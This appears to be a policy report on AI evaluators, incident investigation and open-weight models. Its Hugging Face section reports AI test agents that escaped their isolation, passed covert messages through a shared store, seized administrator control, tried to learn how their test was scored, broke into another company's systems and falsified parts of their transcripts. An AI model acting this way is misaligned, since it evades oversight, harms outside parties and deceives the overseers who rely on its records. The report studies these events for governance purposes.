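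*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better in the long term. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, so it could lose more than its evaluation contract if it reports an unfavourable finding. Goodfire may also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

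Developers also choose their evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard from evaluators that they must be careful because they want developers "to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. This pressure would remain even if someone else paid the evaluators, because they can do little work without access.

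A developer can also restrict who learns of a bad result. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for dictating different terms to each assessor and having the final say on much of what they investigate. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators published them. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding about managers' behaviour. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require developers to let a regulator see evaluators' complete findings too.

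### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken company rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

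OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the two accounts may describe the same conduct, since an employee who tells an evaluator something without permission could be both breaking a confidentiality rule and helping the evaluation. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who saw them may say less to the assessors now arriving. METR's October proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff would help, but only if employees were also protected from dismissal for what they said.

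### State and federal schemes

In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and what should count as an adequate audit. California has thus begun to regulate the supply of evaluators before deciding how much evaluation to require. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028, which gives auditors some time to hire and train people.

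Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act's language, says that verifiers licensed under the bill would compete and could improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved poor. Under the bill, GAO would also check each year whether there are enough assessors. This would warn Congress of a shortage, but GAO could not supply more assessors.

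Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, thinks that without government oversight, verifiers would depend on large developers for revenue and might start "rubber-stamping" their work. A licence that officials can revoke gives verifiers a reason not to do this. But the officials need to recognise poor verification, and the Boeing cases show how difficult that is when the firm's staff know the product much better than the officials do.

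Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. That is a reason for the law to specify what evaluators may see, what they may ask, and how often they must report, since SecureBio's four days might otherwise satisfy it.

### Paying from a common fund

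*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a fund that would select and pay the assessors. It compares the present arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and overlooked signs of fraud. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the leading companies in 2025, this would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, enough for 16 to 79 evaluators at $632,000 a person. That is close to the $10 million to $20 million per developer that twenty officials would cost in the earlier estimate of user fees for five developers.

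The fund would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, which a rule against payment alone would not do. Its weakness is that contributions would be voluntary, so a developer unhappy with an assessment could stop paying or refuse to admit the evaluator the fund had chosen. A compulsory fee, with a legal right of access for the chosen evaluator, would deal with both problems. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, wants governments to contribute to the fund as well. She compares developers that pay their evaluators to the bond sellers who could shop for a favourable rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Public money would make the fund less dependent on a few companies but expose it to the yearly budget disputes that have limited the AI Office.

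### Would the market grow?

If the law required more developers to hire verifiers, more money would go to verification and new organisations would enter the market. Vals AI's growth shows that a testing company can expand quickly, but Vals builds standard tests it can use on many models. An embedded team has to learn about one company, and its members need skills that developers also want and can pay more for. At first, a sudden legal requirement would probably produce longer waits, thinner assessments or less qualified verifiers. Over several years, the prospect of steady work could persuade more people to train for it.

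More developers would also make evaluators more independent, because each evaluator would lose less work by offending one client. With so few frontier developers, each can threaten to take away much of an evaluator's work.

Delegating to verifiers saves a regulator little effort when there are few developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced arrangements with a total of six organisations, so a government that wanted to check the evaluators' work would have to understand six organisations rather than the two it could supervise directly. If six verifiers covered thirty developers, delegation could save a great deal of effort.

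The embedded evaluators announced so far are meant to study the developers' own models and practices. They would not find out what a fine-tuner did with a downloaded model. Companies like Vals could help deployers test models for a particular use, and California's register could help them find an auditor. But a user who has removed a model's safeguards to commit a crime will not hire a verifier, however many there are.

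## The Hugging Face breach: who investigates AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The United States has no agency for investigating AI accidents, so OpenAI investigated itself and invited three outside researchers to examine part of the incident. State officials then issued subpoenas and filed a lawsuit. In the workload formula, investigations are part of cI, the term that grows with the number of incidents. Incidents can happen at companies that use AI models as well as at those that train them.

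### How the two companies found out

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, for which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. They were supposed to work alone and without open internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in earlier training runs had got round both restrictions in May, partly by leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

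On 27 June, responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to ExploitGym and saw that agents were passing messages, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the software store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline and repaired the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

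AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

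OpenAI's own alarm, on 19 July, concerned its internal systems. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

The victim therefore discovered the attack first, and OpenAI learned what its agents had done a week after they finished. A supervisor who regularly spoke to several teams, as bank supervisors do, might have heard about the messages in May and asked about them in July. But the staff on call in June knew about both the messages and the test and let the test continue, and an official might well have accepted their judgement.

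### Three investigators for six days

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings. It also let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigate the agents' behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI published 37 pages and the outside investigators published 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

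METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but as they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run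 the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

Three people could not read all this in six days, since a single transcript was often millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI supplied the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The AI agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR did not notice them lying but could not rule it out. Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts.

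The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's technical report instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, though its shorter summary mentions both motives. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were after the scoring method.

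OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the cases it notes. But it also admits that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators again affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

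A comment on LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complains that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. METR considers the investigation an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because the three investigators learned a lot about the agents in a short time but, under the agreed terms, very little about how the company had let this happen.

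### What state officials could demand

State attorneys general have legal powers that METR lacked, but they acquired them for other purposes. In August, fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. They also demanded that it stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it had them under control. One of the fifteen, Alabama's Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August for safety procedures, records of the models' behaviour and an account of the damage. He relied on consumer protection law, including Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026).

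California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September 2026, then sued on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had already published a detailed technical report.

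Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies. Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) says the investigation concerns the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. A Vietnamese report, Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành xâm nhập*, adds that Mayes's office is collecting access logs from banks but has not named them or the other AI companies.

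If Bonta's account is accurate, three researchers without legal powers received far more useful records than an attorney general with a subpoena. A company expecting a lawsuit has good reason to hand over as little as it can, while OpenAI could set the terms for METR and hope to gain some public trust. Prosecutors also want to establish whether a company broke the law, which may not require finding out why the agents behaved as they did.

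### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches that occurred during their own tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests behind Anthropic's break-ins dated back to April, so some of the disclosures came about three months after the tests. The Australian government did not learn of an incident involving a Medicare portal until months after it happened.

OpenAI kept finding more incidents. In September it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Bonta's office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing.

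Even careful companies revise what they say about an incident as they learn more. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists several corrections, including OpenAI's later statement that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that such changes are acceptable if the company dates them and explains what changed. But outsiders see only the incidents a company has noticed and chosen to publish, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI had more incidents than its competitors or looked harder for them.

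### How accident investigators work

In transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. It did so when it faulted one of them, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), over the Boeing door plug failure.

NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, take evidence and issue subpoenas. Aircraft operators have to report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings. Some evidence is still lost. In the door-plug case, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the accident.

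The NTSB also makes firms "parties" to an investigation. A manufacturer or airline contributes engineers who know the equipment and help gather facts, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board decides the probable cause. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers as representatives, and they must follow the board's confidentiality rules. In June 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed the door-plug investigation with journalists, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information.

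The board does not decide who is legally liable, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Its recommendations are public but not binding, although the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to those addressed to the department. Other agencies can still fine or prosecute the company.

In the mid-2020s the NTSB had roughly 400 employees and a budget of about $140 million a year. Each year it handled around 1,200 American aviation accidents, most of them involving small private aircraft, and far fewer rail, road, ship and pipeline accidents. It can cover so many because it investigates only a few in great depth. For a minor accident, one investigator may work mostly from documents and photographs, sometimes with an FAA inspector visiting the site.

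The United States tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, consisted of officials and private experts who served part-time inside the Department of Homeland Security. The board had no power to compel evidence, but in a severe 2024 report on Microsoft it found that avoidable errors had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were examining Chinese attacks on telephone companies.

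The board's history shows that voluntary cooperation can produce a critical report about a powerful company. But the board's members depended on a department that could end their work in a day. The NTSB has a firmer basis in statute, and its members serve fixed terms, though no agency is entirely safe from political pressure.

### Who has to report an AI incident

An investigator first has to learn that something has happened. The table shows the main reporting duties for developers.

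| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above its thresholds | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |

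California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the EU's code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death.

It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable in California. Most of the state's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents did get round controls, but the investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool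 an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI.

These deadlines also do little good until a company recognises what has happened. OpenAI told the public one day after linking the incident to Hugging Face, well within any of the limits. If a five-day deadline had instead started on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over the software store, OpenAI would have had to report by 10 July, one day before agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Officials could hardly have prevented the attack with a day's notice, but they would have known to ask OpenAI about it when Hugging Face disclosed it.

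The American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, do not require deployers to report incidents. If a bank's AI agent broke into another company's systems, the bank would not have to tell anyone under either law, though a data breach law might require it to if the agent exposed personal information. California accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so a deployer or a victim could report one voluntarily.

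The EU's rules go further, but they do not apply yet. They will require a deployer of a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applications, to report serious incidents to the system's provider and the authorities. Many deployers' systems will not count as high-risk. A regulator that learns about incidents only from frontier developers will therefore miss many that begin with a customer.

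### Five developers, then 500 deployers

Suppose that five developers each report 80 incidents a year. The 80 is Bonta's count for OpenAI, although he does not give the period it covers. Suppose also that 500 deployers each report two a year, which is a guess.

An investigation body might spend one working day reading and sorting each report. It could then give one report in ten a short investigation of 18 staff-days, the time that METR and Redwood's three investigators spent at OpenAI. One in a hundred would receive a full investigation taking two staff-years, another guess. With 220 working days in a year, the body would need the following numbers of investigators:

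| Work | 5 developers (400 reports) | With 500 deployers (1,400 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and sorting | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Short investigations | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| Full investigations | 8 | 28 |
| Total | 13 | 46 |

With a hundred times as many firms, the staff would be only three and a half times as large. At the NTSB's cost of about $350,000 per employee, 46 investigators would cost roughly $16 million a year, excluding computing costs.

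The larger figure may be too high, because deployers' incidents will often be less serious. If only one in 500 of their reports needed a full investigation, 30 people would be enough. But if each deployer reported ten incidents a year at the original proportions, the body would need about 177 people, which is still less than half the size of the NTSB.

A supervisor has to follow each firm even when nothing goes wrong, so at 20 officials per firm, supervising 500 deployers would take 10,000 people. An investigation body could cover them with far fewer people because it would not need to know most of the deployers in advance. But it would usually start work after the harm had happened, and it could act on a deployer's incident only if somebody reported it.

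### Proposals for a permanent investigation body

In 2016, long before the Hugging Face breach, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled partly on the NTSB. METR made a more limited proposal in late July 2026. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

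METR's plan could start quickly because it needs no new law, but it leaves companies to decide which incidents are serious. OpenAI's handling of the June alert is a reason to doubt that they will judge this well, because the staff on call had much of the relevant information and did not see why they should stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

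A public body could itself choose which incidents to investigate. If it had chosen only by the harm caused, it would have passed over everything that happened at OpenAI before 11 July, and perhaps the breach too. It should also investigate some cases in which agents defeated a safeguard the company was relying on, even if nobody outside the company was hurt. When several developers report the same kind of failure, one investigation could cover them all. Examining a few apparently minor reports at random would also be sensible, since a company may understate how serious an incident was.

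Staff may also hide near misses if they expect punishment. In aviation, pilots and mechanics can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA rather than the FAA, which receives about 100,000 reports a year. Employees of AI developers and deployers could use a similar channel. With one in place, what an OpenAI team saw in May might have reached someone outside the company.

Comments on the METR report include a call for laws giving investigators NTSB-level access once an incident passes a set level of severity. For AI, this access would have to include the right to search a company's records directly and to run the model involved. Companies would also have to preserve the model, its training records and the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had kept the model's weights, so an investigator with legal authority could have asked to test whether changing the task or the instructions changed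 the behaviour. Such tests would have helped explain how the behaviour arose, a question METR had to leave aside.

The party system would probably suit AI well. In this case, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the maker of the software store each held part of the evidence, and Hugging Face could have checked OpenAI's version of events against its own logs. Investigators would need strict confidentiality rules, since a full report might reveal trade secrets or help other attackers. But the investigating body would decide what to leave out after hearing the company's reasons, whereas OpenAI made that decision itself in August.

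Such a body should also be separate from the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official reviewing an incident might have licensed the verifier that approved the developer's safeguards, and would then have a reason to play down their failure.

Investigations would be easier to staff than close supervision, but still not easy. Thirteen investigators is a small team, but they would need much the same skills as the evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They would also have to analyse huge volumes of records with AI tools, preferably from a company other than the one under investigation. There are only five frontier developers, so almost every strong model comes from a firm that might be investigated next.

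## Open-weight models: fine-tuners, deployers and users

OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents from records on its computers. If the attackers had used a downloaded open-weight model, its developer would have had no such records, and a supervisory team there would have learned nothing about the attack.

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. One of them is V4 Pro, which the company DeepSeek released in April 2026.

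### Where DeepSeek V4 Pro went

DeepSeek put the weights on the download platform Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. The MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. In late May, DeepSeek's Hugging Face listing showed 2.97 million downloads of V4 Pro in the previous month and 1.72 million of V4 Flash, a smaller version. A copy of the model page saved on another site a few days earlier showed 4.29 million for V4 Pro.

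Neither figure measures the number of users, because an automated system may download the same files hundreds of times, and a hosting company may download them once and serve thousands of customers. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls downloads "a very noisy metric", but still the best one available.

Some of the people who download a model publish their own versions. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4* (2026), from the chip maker AMD, is a compressed copy with 84 downloads in a month. teamblobfish's *DeepSeek V4 Pro GGUF* converts the model so people can run it on their own machines, and includes instructions for connecting it to OpenClaw, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer. Another account's repository, *DSV4 p*, carries DeepSeek's description of the model under a different name. If a government made Hugging Face take down DeepSeek's page, someone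 would still have to find all of these other repositories.

Few people can run the full model at home. Even at half a byte per parameter, its 1.6 trillion parameters need about 800 gigabytes of memory. Many users therefore go through a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and charges for access. Nvidia offers V4 Pro as a trial service under its own terms, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* states that another company developed the model. Fireworks, a host that also lets customers fine-tune, does not record customers' prompts to open models or the models' answers unless the customers agree, according to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). An official who asked Fireworks about a suspicious customer would probably learn who was paying and how much, but not what the customer had done.

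Deployers can rent V4 Pro from a host or run it themselves. By late May, at least 100 small applications on Hugging Face used it. A company that builds the model into its own software does not have to tell anyone.

| Who handles the model | What a regulator could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The weights and published test results; training records only if DeepSeek cooperated | DeepSeek's own service in the regulator's territory, but not existing copies |
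| Download platforms | Who uploads each version, and how often others download it | New downloads from that platform |
| Fine-tuners | The versions they choose to publish | Publication on platforms within its reach |
| Hosts | Customers and payments; prompts only if the host keeps them | A customer's access, or the whole service |
| Deployers | Products in regulated industries; incidents that somebody reports | Sale or use of the product |
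| Private users | Almost nothing before they cause harm | Further harm, once police have identified them |

### The long-tail objection

Critics of developer-focused oversight argue that even a perfect regulator of five American companies would miss the many people who alter models or connect them to tools, as well as developers in other countries.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often at little cost, and can train the model further in skills the developer left out. There are already far too many altered versions for officials to review. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report, counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. Spending one working day on each new Qwen derivative would take 300 to 350 reviewers, more than twice the whole staff of the EU AI Office. Most derivatives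 hardly matter, and a regulator could save much work by looking only at popular ones. (Interconnects leaves out any with five downloads or fewer when it measures adoption.) But someone who altered a model to commit a crime would have no reason to publish it.

Connecting a model to tools can make it more dangerous without changing any of its parameters. For example, a model that could otherwise only explain how a computer network works can try to break into one if it has access to a command line. The developer tests its model with the tools that exist before release, so its safety case can hardly cover the better tools that other people will build afterwards.

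*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studied about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and have since extended their lead. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 41% of downloads in a recent year to Chinese models, and reports that models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads. An American regulator cannot send a supervisory team to DeepSeek's offices, and it would not know which country to ask about many of the models with no clear home country.

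V4 Pro would probably escape the American laws even if DeepSeek were in California. A common approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter for every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on a little over 32 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4 Pro's estimated training compute is less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's and New York's duties begin. It is also just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the estimate leaves out the later stages of training, which may well have taken V4 Pro over that threshold. Other open models seem to be further below it. Epoch estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of general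 capability, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. If Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, Moonshot used less than a tenth as much compute as OpenAI did.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act could in principle apply to fine-tuners, because someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider with legal duties of their own, but the Commission's guidelines make this rare. A modifier normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

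Take a company that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, which is a fairly large project for a business:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The job takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. A single modern AI chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish it in 12 days, and renting the chip at $3 an hour would cost about $900. A third of 10²⁵ operations is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, some 8,000 times as much as the job takes, and even a third of 10²³ is about 80 times as much.

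When a fine-tuner adjusts all of a model's parameters, the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so the fine-tuner becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For V4 Pro, that would be more than ten trillion tokens, which only a company with a serious AI laboratory could manage.

A modifier that crosses the line has duties only for the change it made, such as documenting the new training data, unless the result is a model with systemic risk. A fine-tuner below the line may still have duties under other parts of the Act once those parts apply, for example if it sells the result as a tool for sorting job applications. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company counts as the model's provider.

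The one-third test spares the AI Office from overseeing thousands of small firms, which its small safety unit could not do. But the test measures how much compute someone used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. Removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the original compute, so the people whose changes matter most for safety will nearly always fall outside the rule.

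### How far open models lag behind

The objection matters less if open-weight models are too weak to do serious harm. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at about three months.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that need an expert. It also tested them on simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

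| Open-weight model | Short tasks: about as good as | Simulated networks: about as good as |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI also calculated that a long run on a simulated network would cost $1.19 with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's prices and about $85 with either Claude Opus model. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

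These networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results are better evidence of how models compare than of what they could do to a well-run company. AISI tested only cyber skills, and the lag in biology could be quite different. The institute also warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April.

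Later evidence on that point is mixed. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and AISI tested it together with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat every earlier open-weight model but remained far behind the leading American ones at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October estimate that the best open model, GLM-5.3, trails by six to seven months on cyber tasks. The two April models appeared about that long before October, so the estimate does not settle whether open models have caught up with them.

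Some of the shorter estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. If so, Epoch's estimate of four months might need to be seven or eight. This problem is less likely to affect AISI's estimate because it comes from the institute's own tests.

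### What a regulator can do in four to seven months

AISI regards the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. The lag is four to seven months, which is disappointing because falling training costs alone might have suggested a year or two. That is less time than the Federal Reserve spent drafting an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank, and roughly the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow for writing its first regulations. In that time, a regulator could warn hospitals and software makers but could hardly design a new legal regime.

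Overseeing developers can lengthen this period. AISI counts from a closed model's release, but a supervisor inside the company may learn of a new capability earlier. If officials heard about it three months before release, they would have seven to ten months to prepare. This is probably the best answer to the claim that supervising a few closed developers is useless when open models are available. Officials would still need permission to pass on what they learned, and a developer might object that a warning revealed its plans.

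The time also has to be long enough to put the relevant defence in place. A software company may fix a flaw within days, but its users still have to install the update. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Preparing for a biological attack, by stockpiling protective equipment or developing a vaccine, could easily take longer than seven months.

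The period restarts with every important advance. While a security team spends the summer preparing for one model's abilities, the next closed model may come out.

The lag behind the frontier is shorter for organisations with servers than for people at home. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. For most of that lag, anyone who wanted to use the strongest open models would have had to rent or own more powerful hardware, and hosts would have had some chance of noticing them.

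### Checks on releases and on hosts

The most direct reply to the objection is to test models before their developers publish the weights. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements of this kind even for models somewhat below the frontier. Stricter testing makes sense before an open release because a developer can withdraw a closed model or block a user, but cannot recall published weights. Testers would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and judge the model by what it could do without them.

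Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot promised Kimi K3's weights earlier in July and published them at the end of the month. Officials could have tested the model in the weeks between, but AISI planned to test it once the weights were out. By the time the British and American institutes found that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking, anyone with 1.56 terabytes of storage could have had a copy. Neither government could have forbidden a Chinese company to publish the weights. If American developers alone needed permission to publish, some of their users would switch to Chinese models.

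American policy does not yet go even this far. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Publication does make testing easier for regulators. Officials can download an open-weight model and test it for as long as they like, whereas the EU had to wait for access to Mythos. CAISI published a detailed assessment of GLM-5.2, concluding that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Such an assessment comes too late to prevent the release, but defenders can learn from it what to expect.

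Governments could also put duties on download platforms and hosts. There are far fewer of these than fine-tuners and users, so the argument for watching a small number of firms closely might apply to them too. A platform could check popular derivatives, remove versions advertised as having no safeguards, and keep records of who uploaded them. Hosts could verify the identity of large customers and look for signs of an attack in progress.

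For commercial reasons, Moonshot AI's licence for *Kimi-K3* requires a company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in any 12 months. Moonshot should therefore know which large companies host its model, and a government could require developers to share such a list. However, the licence exempts internal use and doesn't count companies that build the model into a feature of their own product as hosts, and criminals would presumably ignore it.

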